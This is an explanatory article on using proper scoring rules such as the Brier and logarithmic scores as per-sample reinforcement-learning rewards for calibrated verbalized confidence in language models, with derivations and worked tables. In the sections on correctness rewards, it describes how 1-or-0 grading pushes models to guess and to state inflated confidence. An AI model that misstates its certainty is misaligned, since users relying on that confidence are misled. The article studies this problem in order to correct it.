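# Proper scoring rules as per-sample rewards for calibrated confidence

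## What does it mean for stated confidence to be calibrated?

A language model can state the probability that its answer is correct. These probabilities are calibrated when they match how often the answers are right, so about eight in ten answers marked "80%" should be correct. People and programs can then use the probability to decide when to act on an answer and when to check it. Training for calibration is difficult because calibration is measured over many answers, while reinforcement learning, the usual way to train reasoning models, rewards one answer at a time. The standard solution is to base the reward on a proper scoring rule, a type of formula long used in weather forecasting.

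Suppose a model answers 100 questions and writes "80% confident" after every one. If 80 of the answers are right, the model is calibrated on this set. If 60 are right it is overconfident, and if 95 are right it is underconfident. A single answer usually can't show which of these is true, because even the calibrated model gets 20 answers wrong and even the overconfident one gets 60 right. The exception is at the extremes, where a single wrong answer marked "100%" shows that such answers are not always right. Even 100 answers are a fairly small sample. If each has an independent 0.8 chance of being right, the number of right answers has a standard deviation of 4, so a count of 76 or 84 would be unremarkable.

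For this reason Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, call calibration a "population-level property". Let q be the confidence that the model states. The model is calibrated if P(correct | stated confidence = q) = q for every value of q that it uses. This is stricter than requiring average confidence to match average accuracy, which a model can achieve by being overconfident on half its answers and underconfident on the other half. Confidence must match accuracy at each level separately, just as it should rain on 30% of the days for which a weather forecaster gives a "30% chance of rain".

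The number q is the model's *verbalized confidence*, meaning that it appears in the output text. In *Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022) trained GPT-3 to give its confidence with its answers. They believed it was the first model to express calibrated uncertainty about its own answers in natural language. Confidence can also come from the probabilities that a model assigns to the tokens (words or pieces of words) of its answer. The two can differ, and a user normally sees only the text.

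### Whose probability?

Once a model has written "4,817 × 3,962 = 19,084,954", the answer is either correct or incorrect. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) acknowledge in a footnote to *Beyond Binary Rewards* that the objective probability of success is by then 0 or 1, but that a predictor with limited information or limited computation can still be uncertain. The success probability p is therefore the chance that the answer will be marked correct, given the information available to the model and what it can work out from that information.

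So p can change while the model is writing. *CALIBER* (Finlay, Kurien and colleagues, 2026) separates the probability of success given only the question from the probability given the question, the written reasoning and the answer. If a model solves a certain problem in 60% of its attempts, p is 0.6 before it starts. If a check at the end comes out well in half of the attempts, and those attempts are right 90% of the time, against 30% for the rest, then p after the check is 0.9 or 0.3, which average to 0.6. A model that writes 0.6 at the start is calibrated, and so is one that writes 0.9 or 0.3 at the end, depending on the check, though the second has used more information. Most training methods have the model state its confidence after the answer.

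A model that always writes q = p is calibrated, but calibration doesn't require q = p. A model can ignore the check, write 0.6 after every attempt, and still be perfectly calibrated if 60% of its attempts are correct.

### Two measures and their blind spots

The most common measure of miscalibration is the expected calibration error, or ECE. One sorts the answers into bins of similar confidence, takes the gap between mean confidence and share correct in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by the number of answers in it. Here are ten answers in two bins:

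| Bin | Stated confidence and outcome | Mean confidence | Share correct | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 or below | 0.10 wrong, 0.20 wrong, 0.30 right, 0.40 wrong, 0.50 right | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| Above 0.5 | 0.70 right, 0.75 wrong, 0.80 right, 0.85 wrong, 0.90 right | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 |

Each bin holds half of the answers, so ECE = 0.5 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.20 = 0.15. The model is underconfident in the lower bin and overconfident in the upper one, but ECE does not distinguish between the two.

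ECE also depends heavily on the bins. If all ten answers go into one bin, the two errors partly cancel and ECE drops to 0.05, the difference between mean confidence (0.55) and accuracy (0.50). If each answer gets its own bin, ECE rises to 0.41, because each confidence is compared with an accuracy of either 0 or 1. Ten answers are far too few for a real measurement, but the dependence on bins does not vanish with more data, and Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense complain that researchers rarely justify their choice of bins.

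ECE has a worse defect for training. A model that always states its overall accuracy has an ECE of zero, but its stated confidence doesn't help the user decide which answers to doubt. Hartline, Hu and Wu (2025), in *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure*, show that this strategy can get a lower ECE than honest reporting. In their example, the true probabilities lie anywhere between 1/3 and 2/3, and one forecaster reports each of them exactly. Practically all the reports differ, so without binning each is compared with its own single outcome, and the honest forecaster's ECE is at least 1/3. A second forecaster who says 0.5 every time has an ECE that approaches zero as the sample grows. They also prove that, for binned ECE and the other calibration measures in use when they wrote, replacing all of a forecaster's predictions with their average never increases the measured error, whatever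 the outcomes were. In the table above, changing all ten confidences to 0.55 would cut ECE from 0.15 to 0.05.

Researchers add a measure of ranking to detect the uninformative model. AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. The table has five right and five wrong answers, which make 25 pairs. The right answer has the higher confidence in 17 of them, so AUROC is 17/25 = 0.68. A coin toss would give 0.5, as would the model that always states the same number.

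AUROC depends only on the order of the confidences, so halving every confidence in the table leaves it at 0.68. ECE rises to 0.225 if the answers stay in the same two groups. The two measures can also rank real methods in opposite orders. Damani and colleagues compared several ways of attaching a confidence to one trained model's answers on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs. The average probability of the answer's tokens had the best AUROC in the comparison, 0.72, but a poor ECE of 0.36. A linear probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activations, had a much better ECE of 0.10 but an AUROC of 0.55, hardly above chance.

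Documents released with new models rarely include either figure. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense looked at reports for nine recent model families, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and found no calibration results in any. They present this as an illustration and say they may have missed isolated cases.

### What the correctness reward pays for

In reinforcement learning, a language model receives a prompt, here a question, and generates a *rollout*, a complete output containing some reasoning, an answer and, if the prompt asks for it, a confidence. A program then computes a number, the *reward*, from the rollout, and the training algorithm adjusts the model to make higher-reward outputs more likely. Since the same prompt can lead to many different rollouts, the objective is a high *expected reward*, the average reward over possible outcomes, weighted by probability. For questions with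 checkable answers, the standard choice is the *correctness reward*, which is 1 if the answer matches the reference and 0 otherwise.

Much of the work on confidence uses Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), an algorithm introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). GRPO samples a group of rollouts for the same question, subtracts the group's mean reward from each reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result, called the *advantage*, determines how strongly the algorithm raises or lowers a rollout's probability. If two of eight rollouts are correct and earn a reward of 1 while the rest earn 0, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct rollout has an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. In the basic version, every token in a rollout gets the same advantage, including the digits of the stated confidence. If all eight rollouts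 earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that question.

The algorithm compares the rollouts in a group only after their rewards are fixed. Each rollout's correctness reward depends only on that rollout and its mark. Comparing that reward with the other seven shows whether 1 is a good result on this question, but it does not test whether the eight stated confidences agree with the share of correct answers.

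Now add a confidence q to the output and keep the correctness reward. An answer with success probability p earns

p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p,

and q appears nowhere in the expression. With p = 0.7, the expected reward is 0.7 whether the model writes 0.99, 0.70 or 0.05. When the confidence comes after the answer, the mark is already settled by the time the model writes q, and on average the reward pushes q in no direction at all. The numbers may still drift during training, through sampling noise or as a side effect of changes that help the answers, and experiments often find that they end up too high. But nothing in the reward would correct such a drift.

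The same arithmetic penalizes a model for admitting ignorance. "I don't know" does not match the reference, so it earns 0, while a guess with a 5% chance of being right earns 0.05 on average. GRPO amplifies this small difference whenever a guess is correct. If seven of eight rollouts abstain and the eighth guesses correctly, the guess has an advantage of about +2.6 and each abstention about −0.4, so GRPO makes abstaining less likely.

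In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (*Nature*, 2026), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues prove that if a benchmark's grader gives 1 for a correct response and 0 for anything else, including abstentions, then abstaining is never optimal, whatever the test-taker believes about the right answer. An abstention always scores 0, while some other response must be correct, so at least one response has a positive chance of scoring 1. Their example is SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. OpenAI's o4-mini answers nearly all of them and gets more than three quarters wrong. GPT-5-mini abstains often and makes far fewer errors, yet o4-mini scores slightly higher on accuracy.

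They also tried a simple remedy on four frontier models, in which the model generates two responses and abstains if it judges them inconsistent. For Gemini 3 Pro, this lowered accuracy from 0.71 to 0.61. When the same outputs were scored with −1 for each error, the remedy raised the score from 0.43 to 0.52. The other three models showed the same reversal. So a developer who selects on accuracy would have rejected a change that cut errors in every model. These results are about evaluation, and extending them to training is an inference, though an easy one when the training reward is the same 1-or-0 grade.

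Kalai and colleagues propose stating the penalty for an error in the question itself. If a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses L points, and an abstention scores zero, guessing has a positive expected score when p − (1 − p)L > 0, or p > L/(1 + L). Penalties of 1, 3, and 9 put the threshold at 50%, 75%, and 90%. This removes the incentive to guess when confidence is below the threshold, but it reveals little about p, since the response indicates only whether the model's estimate is above or below the threshold. Someone with a different tolerance for error would need to ask again with a different penalty.

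A stated probability would serve all of these users at once. It would also make guessing mostly harmless, since a guess with a 5% chance of being right misleads nobody if it is labeled "5%". But a reward for correctness alone gives the model no reason to write 5% instead of 95%, because the reward is the same either way. A per-sample reward has to supply that reason from a single rollout, which has one stated probability and one correctness grade, even though calibration can only be judged across many rollouts.

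## How can a score on one answer reward an honest probability?

Suppose that the model has already written its answer and has only the confidence left to choose. Let a be the grade, 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong, and let p be the success probability as before. The model writes q, the grader produces a, and the reward is some formula in q and a. It can't be a formula in p, because nobody running the training knows p. The problem is to find a formula whose average is nevertheless highest when q = p. (Treating the answer as fixed leaves out a real complication, which is that a model might choose its answer to suit the score.)

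### The Brier score

The Brier score is the squared difference (q − a)². Lower is better, so the reward is −(q − a)². With probability p the answer is correct and the loss is (1 − q)². With probability 1 − p it is wrong and the loss is q². The expected loss is therefore

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q²
= q² − 2pq + p
= (q − p)² + p(1 − p),

where the last step adds and subtracts p². The term p(1 − p) does not contain q, so the model can do nothing about it. The term (q − p)² is zero when q = p and positive otherwise. The expected loss is lowest when the model states exactly p.

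If an answer has probability p = 0.7 of being correct, stating 0.7 gives an expected loss of p(1 − p) = 0.21. Stating 0.9 adds 0.2² = 0.04, for an expected loss of 0.25, and stating 1 adds 0.3² = 0.09, for 0.30.

On most individual answers, though, a model that is right 70% of the time gets a smaller penalty for stating 0.9 than for stating 0.7. When the answer is right, the penalties are 0.01 and 0.09, so exaggerating reduces the penalty by 0.08. When the answer is wrong, they are 0.81 and 0.49, so exaggerating increases it by 0.32. On average, exaggerating increases the penalty by 0.3 × 0.32 − 0.7 × 0.08 = 0.04. A single reward is therefore poor evidence of whether the model was honest, but reinforcement learning aims to raise the average reward, which is higher when the model states 0.7.

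The score comes from weather forecasting. In *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, Brier (1950) complained that forecasters were tempted to play the verification system. It was often easier to work out how a forecast would affect their score than to predict the weather, so they might "hedge" by issuing a forecast that differed from what they expected. Brier wanted a score that gave them no reason to hedge.

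Brier's example has ten forecasts, with rain on three of the occasions. A forecaster who can't tell one occasion from another does best by saying 30% every time. Brier added the squared errors for "rain" and "no rain", so his figures are twice what (q − a)² gives. On his scale, a constant 30% scores 0.42 and a constant 20% scores 0.44. Halved, these are 0.21 and 0.22, which match the formula. The unavoidable part is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21, and saying 20% adds (0.2 − 0.3)² = 0.01. On the halved scale, a forecaster who always said 0% because dry weather was more likely would score 0.30.

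### The logarithmic score

The logarithmic score is the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to what happened. As a reward it is ln q for a correct answer and ln(1 − q) for a wrong one, with an expected value of

p ln q + (1 − p) ln(1 − q).

The slope of this expression with respect to q is

p/q − (1 − p)/(1 − q) = (p − q) / (q(1 − q)).

The denominator is positive for every q between 0 and 1, so the slope has the same sign as p − q. As q increases, expected reward rises until q reaches p and then falls, so the maximum is again at q = p.

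Statisticians usually trace the logarithmic score to I. J. Good. In a 1951 lecture to the Royal Statistical Society, published as *Rational Decisions* (1952, reprinted 1992), Good suggested a method for encouraging people to estimate probabilities accurately and noted its connection with information theory. Both the logarithmic score and the Brier score are still in everyday use for human forecasters. According to *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025), the forecasting site Good Judgment Open uses the Brier score, and Metaculus, another forecasting site, uses the logarithmic score.

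Here are the expected losses for an answer with p = 0.7. The last column uses the absolute error |q − a|, which seems an equally reasonable choice of loss.

| Stated confidence q | Brier loss | Logarithmic loss | Absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| 0.7 | 0.21 | 0.61 | 0.42 |
| 0.9 | 0.25 | 0.76 | 0.34 |
| 1 | 0.30 | infinite | 0.30 |

The expected logarithmic loss at q = 1 is infinite because the answer has a 30% chance of being wrong, and the model gave that outcome a probability of zero. At q = 0.99, the loss is finite, but reducing q slightly lowers it at a rate of about 29 per unit of q, compared with 0.58 for the expected Brier loss. Both expected losses are lowest at q = 0.7, but the two rules can penalize other reports very differently.

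### Why absolute error fails

In the last column of the table the lowest loss is at q = 1. The expected absolute error is

p(1 − q) + (1 − p)q = p + (1 − 2p)q,

which for p = 0.7 is 0.7 − 0.4q. This falls all the way as q rises, so the best report is full certainty. For any p above one half the best report is 1, and for any p below one half it is 0. (At exactly one half every report does equally well.) A model that learned to minimize this loss perfectly would write "100%" on answers with a 51% chance of being right.

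This failure is slightly surprising, because the absolute error is the square root of the Brier loss. On any single answer, both measures favor whichever of two confidences is closer to the outcome, and they differ only in how much better they score it. Squaring penalizes one large miss more than several small ones that add up to the same error. Without squaring, an occasional large miss is worth accepting in exchange for smaller misses on the other answers.

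In *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (2005 report, journal article 2007), Gneiting and Raftery discuss the same mistake in the form of a "linear score", which equals the probability (or probability density) that the forecaster gave to what happened. With a yes-or-no outcome, this is q for a correct answer and 1 − q for a wrong one, which can be written as 1 − |q − a|. They note that the score is improper "despite its intuitive appeal".

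In their definition, a scoring rule is *proper* if no report has a better expected score than the true probability, and *strictly proper* if every other report has a worse one. The strict version matters for training. The correctness reward from the previous section averages p whatever probability the model reports, so it is proper, but it doesn't reward an honest report more than any other.

Waghmare and Ziegel point out that multiplying a strictly proper score by a positive constant, or adding an amount that depends only on the outcome, doesn't change the best report. A bonus for correct answers is an addition of this kind as long as the answer is fixed. Taking the square root of the score, however, can change the best report.

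### Every proper rule is a family of tangent lines

The Brier and logarithmic formulas look unrelated, but one construction produces both of them and every other proper rule as well. Write S(q, 1) for the reward when the model states q and is right, and S(q, 0) for the reward when it states q and is wrong. The expected reward is

p × S(q, 1) + (1 − p) × S(q, 0).

Each confidence q has its own straight line when the expected reward is plotted against p. The line's height at p = 0 is the reward for a wrong answer, and its height at p = 1 is the reward for a right one.

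On a graph with p from 0 to 1 on the horizontal axis and expected reward on the vertical axis, the curve p² − p starts at 0, falls to −0.25 in the middle and rises back to 0. The curve is convex, meaning that it bends upward everywhere, so for every q, the straight line tangent to the curve at p = q touches it only there and lies below it everywhere else.

An answer with p = 0.7 corresponds to a vertical line at 0.7. By choosing q, the model chooses a tangent to the curve, and the best choice is the tangent that crosses the vertical line at the highest point. No tangent can cross it above the curve. The tangent at q = 0.7 touches the curve there, so it crosses at the maximum, −0.21. The tangent at q = 0.9 runs from −0.81 at the left edge to −0.01 at the right edge and crosses at −0.25, which is 0.04 lower. These are the Brier rewards from before, since the curve p² − p generates the Brier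 score.

The picture also shows how a reward can depend on p when nobody knows p. The training program only needs the line's heights at the two edges, and the grade determines which of them it gives as the reward. It gives the right-edge height with probability p, so the average reward is the line's height at p.

In symbols, let G be the curve and G′ its slope. Gneiting and Raftery give the rewards as

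S(q, 1) = G(q) + (1 − q)G′(q),
S(q, 0) = G(q) − qG′(q).

Weighting the two rewards by p and 1 − p gives G(q) + (p − q)G′(q), which is the height at p of the tangent drawn at q. With G(q) = q² − q, the rewards are −(1 − q)² and −q². With G(q) = q ln q + (1 − q) ln(1 − q), they are ln q and ln(1 − q). The logarithmic penalty is unlimited because the curve becomes vertical at both ends, so as q approaches one end, the tangent's height at the other end falls toward minus infinity.

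The construction also works in reverse, from any proper rule to a convex curve. The curve plots the honest report's expected reward at each p. Because the rule is proper, no other report's line is higher at that p, so the curve is the upper edge of a collection of straight lines. Such an edge is always convex, and the honest report's line touches it at p. McCarthy stated the result in 1956, Savage developed it in 1971, and Gneiting and Raftery proved a version that covers forecasts of almost any kind of quantity. Apart from a technical condition on infinite scores, choosing a proper rule amounts to choosing a convex curve.

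If the curve has a straight stretch, one line touches it along the whole stretch, and the rule is proper but not strictly proper. The zero-one score, for example, gives 1 if the outcome the model rated more likely happens. Its curve is a V with the point at p = 0.5. When p = 0.7, every confidence above 0.5 scores 0.7 on average, so the rule does not reward reporting 0.7 over 0.95.

The upper edge for absolute error is also a V, with its point at a height of −0.5. All of the lines pass through that point, and the line for q = 0.7 touches the V only there. At p = 0.7, that line is at −0.42, below the line for q = 1 at −0.30. Honest reports get the best available reward only at the point of the V and at the two edges of the graph.

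### Averaging over users with different thresholds

Another derivation, less abstract than choosing a convex curve, starts from the people who will use the confidence. Suppose a user with threshold t accepts an answer only if the stated confidence is at least t, and otherwise treats it as "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues addressed this situation by stating in the question a penalty for wrong answers. A penalty of t/(1 − t) puts the threshold at t.

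Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, first tried that approach, drawing a random t for each training question and putting it in the prompt. The model's refusals hardly changed with t. The researchers then had the model state a confidence instead and averaged the payoff over all the thresholds a user might have.

The first step is to rescale the payoffs to keep them bounded. An accepted answer earns +1 if it is correct and −1 if it is wrong, and a rejected answer earns 2t − 1. Accepting an answer that is correct with probability p earns 2p − 1 on average, which is more than rejecting it earns exactly when p is greater than t. For a very demanding user, with t near 1, a rejection earns almost as much as an accepted correct answer.

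Suppose thresholds are spread uniformly between 0 and 1. Users with thresholds from 0 to q accept the answer, and together they contribute q(2a − 1). Users with thresholds from q to 1 reject it. They contribute the integral of 2t − 1 from q to 1, which is q − q². The total is

q(2a − 1) + q − q² = 2qa − q².

Since a is either 0 or 1, a² = a, so 2qa − q² = a − (q − a)². This is the Brier reward plus a correctness reward of a, the sum that Damani and colleagues use for training. With the answer fixed, a does not depend on q, so the best report is still q = p.

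The derivation shows that if users' thresholds are uniform, the Brier loss from misreporting equals the average amount users lose by deciding on the wrong probability. If p = 0.7 and the model states q = 0.9, only users with thresholds between 0.7 and 0.9 accept an answer they should have rejected. A user with a threshold of 0.8 gets 0.4 on average from accepting and would have had 0.6 from rejecting. The misled users are a fifth of the total and lose 0.2 on average, so the average loss over all users is 0.04, which equals (q − p)².

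The users' thresholds needn't be uniformly distributed. When the model raises q slightly, only users whose threshold is at q switch from rejecting the answer to accepting it. If the answer is right, each of them gains 1 − (2q − 1) = 2(1 − q). If it is wrong, each loses 2q. Let w(q) be the weight of users at that threshold. The reward for a right answer then rises with q at the rate 2(1 − q)w(q), and the reward for a wrong one falls at the rate 2q·w(q).

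Setting w(q) = 1 gives the slopes of −(1 − q)² and −q², which are the two rewards of the Brier score. Setting w(q) = 1/(q(1 − q)) gives 2/q and −2/(1 − q), which are the slopes of 2 ln q and 2 ln(1 − q), or twice the logarithmic score.

The weight 1/(t(1 − t)) is 4 at a threshold of 0.5 and about 101 at 0.01 or 0.99. The logarithmic score therefore suits a population made up mostly of people who will accept nearly any answer and people who will accept almost none. This may be appropriate for a tool whose answers feed into very high-stakes decisions, but it seems harder to justify for a trivia assistant.

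The total of these weights is infinite, so Wu and colleagues leave out thresholds below a small number ε or above 1 − ε. After rescaling, the reward stays between −1 and +1. But without those thresholds, the rule is no longer strict at the extremes. If ε is 0.01, a model that is 99.5% sure earns the same whether it writes 0.99 or 1, because no user in the population has a threshold between the two.

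Gneiting and Raftery present Schervish's 1989 theorem that, under mild conditions, every proper rule for yes-or-no outcomes is a weighted mixture over thresholds. The rule is strictly proper if every interval of thresholds has some weight. The weight at each threshold is proportional to the curvature of the convex curve at that point, so the two constructions describe the same set of rules. A rule with all its weight at t = 0.5 amounts to the zero-one score. That score can't separate 0.7 from 0.95 because a user with a threshold of 0.5 treats them alike.

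### Confidence in whole percentages

A language model writes its confidence in tokens, so it may be unable to state p exactly. This does little harm under the Brier score. The avoidable loss from reporting q is (q − p)², so the best available report is the one nearest to p, and a model with p = 0.667 should write 67%. Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *ConfTuner*, prove a version of this for a model that could spread its probability over several confidence tokens. Their loss weights the squared error for each of the 101 tokens from 0 to 100 by the model's probability of writing that token. The expected loss is lowest when the model puts all of its probability on the token nearest to p, so varying between 60% and 75% would not reduce it.

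The logarithmic score differs from the Brier score near 0% and 100%. Suppose the model can only write multiples of 10% and p = 0.97. Under the Brier score, the best report is 100%, which is off by 0.03. Under the logarithmic score, 100% has an infinite expected loss, so the best report is 90%, even though it is off by 0.07.

### From one answer to many

Training covers many questions, and p differs from one to the next. This adds little difficulty with a per-sample reward, because the average reward is a sum of terms, one for each output, and the confidence stated in an output affects only its own term. If the model can set each confidence separately, the sum is highest when each term is as high as possible. Waghmare and Ziegel give the general theorem that a rule is strictly proper if and only if the average score over all inputs is best exactly when the report matches the true probability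 for each input, apart from a set of inputs with probability zero.

Calibration then follows by averaging. Take all the outputs in which the model states some value c. The share of them that should be correct is the average of their success probabilities. If the model is honest, each of those probabilities equals its stated confidence, which is c, so the average is c too:

P(correct | q = c) = average of p where q = c = c.

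Suppose a model states 80% on 100 arithmetic problems and on 50 history questions, and p is 0.8 for each. The expected number of correct answers is 80 + 40 = 120 out of 150, or 80%. The same holds at every other confidence level the model uses, so it is calibrated over the whole set, even though each reward depended on only one answer.

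## Does a proper scoring rule reward calibration itself?

A strictly proper scoring rule rewards a model for stating each answer's probability of success, which is not exactly the same as rewarding calibration. A model that states these probabilities is calibrated, but a model can also be calibrated in other ways that receive a lower reward.

Suppose a model faces two equally common kinds of question and can tell them apart. It answers the hard kind correctly with probability 0.2 and the easy kind with probability 0.8. Here are three ways for it to state its confidence, with the expected Brier loss of each from the formula (q − p)² + p(1 − p).

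| Confidence on hard / easy questions | Calibrated? | Expected Brier loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 / 0.8 | yes | 0.16 |
| 0.3 / 0.7 | no, off by 0.1 at both levels | 0.17 |
| 0.5 / 0.5 | yes | 0.25 |

The model that always states 0.5 is right half the time, so it is perfectly calibrated, yet it has the highest loss of the three. The model that states 0.3 and 0.7 is miscalibrated, but its loss is only 0.01 above the honest model's. Even models with much larger calibration errors have a lower loss than the one that always states 0.5. Stating 0.45 and 0.55 gives an ECE of 0.25 and a Brier loss of about 0.22, and exaggerating to 0 and 1 gives an ECE of 0.2 and a loss of 0.20.

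So when neither of two models is at the optimum, the one with the lower Brier loss may be the worse calibrated. (This matters in practice because training usually stops short of the optimum.)

Statisticians generally regard this as a merit of the Brier score. DeGroot and Fienberg (1983), in *On Comparing Probability Forecasters*, call such a constant forecaster "clearly useless" despite its perfect calibration. Foster and Hart (2022) argue that anyone testing forecasters for expertise should use the Brier score, because a forecaster can always make the calibration error arbitrarily small.

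### Splitting the Brier score into three parts

In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy showed how much of a Brier score comes from miscalibration. Group N answers by stated confidence. Let nₖ be the number of answers with confidence qₖ, let fₖ be the share of them that are right, and let f be the share of all answers that are right. Then

Brier loss = Σ (nₖ/N)(qₖ − fₖ)² − Σ (nₖ/N)(fₖ − f)² + f(1 − f).

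The first term is the calibration error, which resembles ECE but with the gaps squared. The second is the *resolution*, which measures how far accuracy at each confidence level is from overall accuracy. Higher resolution is better, so this term has a minus sign. The third is the *outcome uncertainty*, which depends only on how often the model is right.

Siegert, in *Simplifying and generalising Murphy’s Brier score decomposition*, gives a shorter derivation than Murphy's that also makes the terms easier to interpret. It compares the loss of the model's confidences with the losses of two substitutes. The first is a recalibrated version, which replaces each stated confidence with the share of right answers at that level. The second is a constant equal to overall accuracy. The calibration error is the amount by which recalibration would lower the loss. The resolution is how much lower the recalibrated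 version's loss is than the constant's, and the outcome uncertainty is the constant's own loss.

For the model that states 0.3 and 0.7, the recalibrated version is 0.2 and 0.8. The three losses are 0.17, 0.16 and 0.25, so the calibration error is 0.01, the resolution is 0.09 and the outcome uncertainty is 0.25:

| Confidence on hard / easy questions | Calibration error | Resolution | Outcome uncertainty | Brier loss |
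|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 / 0.8 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.16 |
| 0.3 / 0.7 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.17 |
| 0.5 / 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.8 / 0.2 | 0.36 | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.52 |

The constant model has 0.09 less resolution than the honest model, while the model that reports 0.3 and 0.7 adds only 0.01 of calibration error. The model in the last row has its labels backwards. It separates hard questions from easy ones as well as the honest model does, so its resolution is the same and all of its extra loss is calibration error.

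Siegert's subtraction works for other scores too. Under the logarithmic score, the model at 0.3 and 0.7 has a calibration error of 0.026, a resolution of 0.193 and an outcome uncertainty of 0.693, so its loss is 0.026 − 0.193 + 0.693 = 0.526. Waghmare and Ziegel give a version for forecasts of any kind of outcome, and call the three parts miscalibration, discrimination and uncertainty.

DeGroot and Fienberg prove that every proper rule splits into a calibration part and a part that measures how well the forecaster sorts the occasions. Their proof uses the convex curve from the previous section. When a calibrated model states q, its expected reward is the height of the curve at q, so its average reward is the average height over the confidences it states. Because the curve is convex, spreading those confidences out around the same mean raises the average reward. With the Brier curve p² − p,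 a calibrated model that states 0.2 and 0.8 equally often has an average reward of −0.16, while one that always states 0.5 has an average reward of −0.25.

They call one calibrated forecaster more *refined* than another if adding random noise to the first one's forecasts could produce the second one's. Every strictly proper rule gives the more refined forecaster the better score, but refinement doesn't rank every pair. For example, another calibrated model, with different knowledge, might state 0 on 15% of questions, 1 on another 15%, and 0.5 on the rest. Its Brier loss is 0.175, worse than the 0.16 of the model that states 0.2 and 0.8, but its logarithmic loss is 0.485, better than that model's 0.500. Both models are perfectly calibrated, so the choice between them depends on the rule. The logarithmic score gives more weight than the Brier score to users whose thresholds are close to 0 or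 1.

As with ECE, estimating the three parts from real data requires binning when the answers all have different confidences. Without it, the whole Brier loss counts as calibration error, even for an honest model. But Siegert notes that after binning, the parts no longer add up to the Brier loss. The ten answers used earlier to illustrate ECE have a Brier loss of 0.2375, while the three parts computed from their two bins give 0.025 − 0.01 + 0.25 = 0.265. The totals differ because the binned formula replaces each confidence with the mean of its bin, ignoring differences within the bin.

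### No per-sample reward has exactly the calibrated models as its optima

No per-sample reward makes all calibrated models do equally well and every miscalibrated model do worse, though a developer who cared only about calibration might look for one. The two kinds of question are enough to prove this.

Take any per-sample reward at all. Let H(q) be the expected reward for stating q on a hard question, and E(q) the expected reward for stating q on an easy one. Suppose that 0.2/0.8 and 0.5/0.5 are both optimal, with the highest possible average reward M. The two kinds are equally common, so

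H(0.2) + E(0.8) = 2M,
H(0.5) + E(0.5) = 2M.

Add the two lines and regroup the terms:

[H(0.5) + E(0.8)] + [H(0.2) + E(0.5)] = 4M.

Each bracket is twice the average reward of some model, so neither can exceed 2M. Since they add up to 4M, both must equal 2M. The model that states 0.5 on hard questions and 0.8 on easy ones is therefore also optimal. But this model is miscalibrated, because it states 0.5 only on hard questions, and only 20% of its answers to those are right. A per-sample reward that makes both calibrated models optimal must therefore make a miscalibrated one optimal too.

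The proof holds for any reward formula, even one that differs from question to question, as long as the reward for an answer to a hard question doesn't depend on the confidence the model states on easy ones. But in calibration, whether "50%" is an acceptable label for hard questions depends on which other questions the model gives that label.

Under the Brier score, the model that states 0.5 on hard questions and 0.8 on easy ones has an expected loss of 0.205. A model that tosses a coin before each answer, stating the honest probability on heads and 0.5 on tails, has the same expected loss, the average of 0.16 and 0.25. This second model is calibrated, because its "50%" answers are evenly divided between hard and easy questions. DeGroot and Fienberg note that choosing at random between two calibrated forecasters always preserves calibration. So two models can have the same average reward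 even though one is perfectly calibrated and the other is overconfident by 0.3 on half its answers.

Averaging two calibrated forecasts, unlike choosing between them at random, can produce a miscalibrated one. The average of 0.2/0.8 and 0.5/0.5 is 0.35/0.65, which is off by 0.15 at both levels. Its Brier loss is still lower, at about 0.18, than that of the calibrated forecaster who chooses between the two at random.

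A per-sample reward can still have a single optimum that happens to be calibrated. For example, the reward −(q − 0.5)² ignores the grade and is highest only when the model always reports 0.5. That model is calibrated only if half the answers are right, which the developer would have to know in advance. A strictly proper rule needs no such knowledge, and its optimum is the calibrated model that uses all the information available about each answer.

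If the model could not distinguish hard questions from easy ones, its honest confidence would be 0.5 for both. Learning to distinguish them would lower its best achievable loss from 0.25 to 0.16. A proper rule therefore rewards the model for learning which answers are doubtful, while a reward for calibration alone would not.

### Using ECE as the reward for a batch

The proof does not apply to a reward that depends on many answers together. One such reward is the negative of the ECE over a batch of graded answers, shared by every answer in the batch. But, as noted earlier, ECE can be lower for a constant report than for the truth, and this also happens with the two kinds of question.

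In a batch of ten hard and ten easy questions, an honest model states 20% confidence on the hard ones and 80% on the easy ones, so its ECE is computed over two groups of ten. The number of right answers in each group usually differs a little from 2 or 8 by chance, which makes the expected ECE 0.097. A model that always states 50% has one group of twenty, in which chance errors on hard and easy questions partly cancel, and its expected ECE is 0.069. A model that always states 55% is miscalibrated, but its expected ECE of 0.081 is still lower than the honest model's.

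A larger batch would reveal that the model at 0.55 is miscalibrated, but honest reporting still would not give the lowest expected ECE. As the batch grows, the expected ECEs of the honest model and the constant 0.5 model both shrink toward zero, but the honest model's stays about 1.4 times as large. Each extra confidence level a model uses adds its own sampling error, so ECE penalizes the model for making distinctions.

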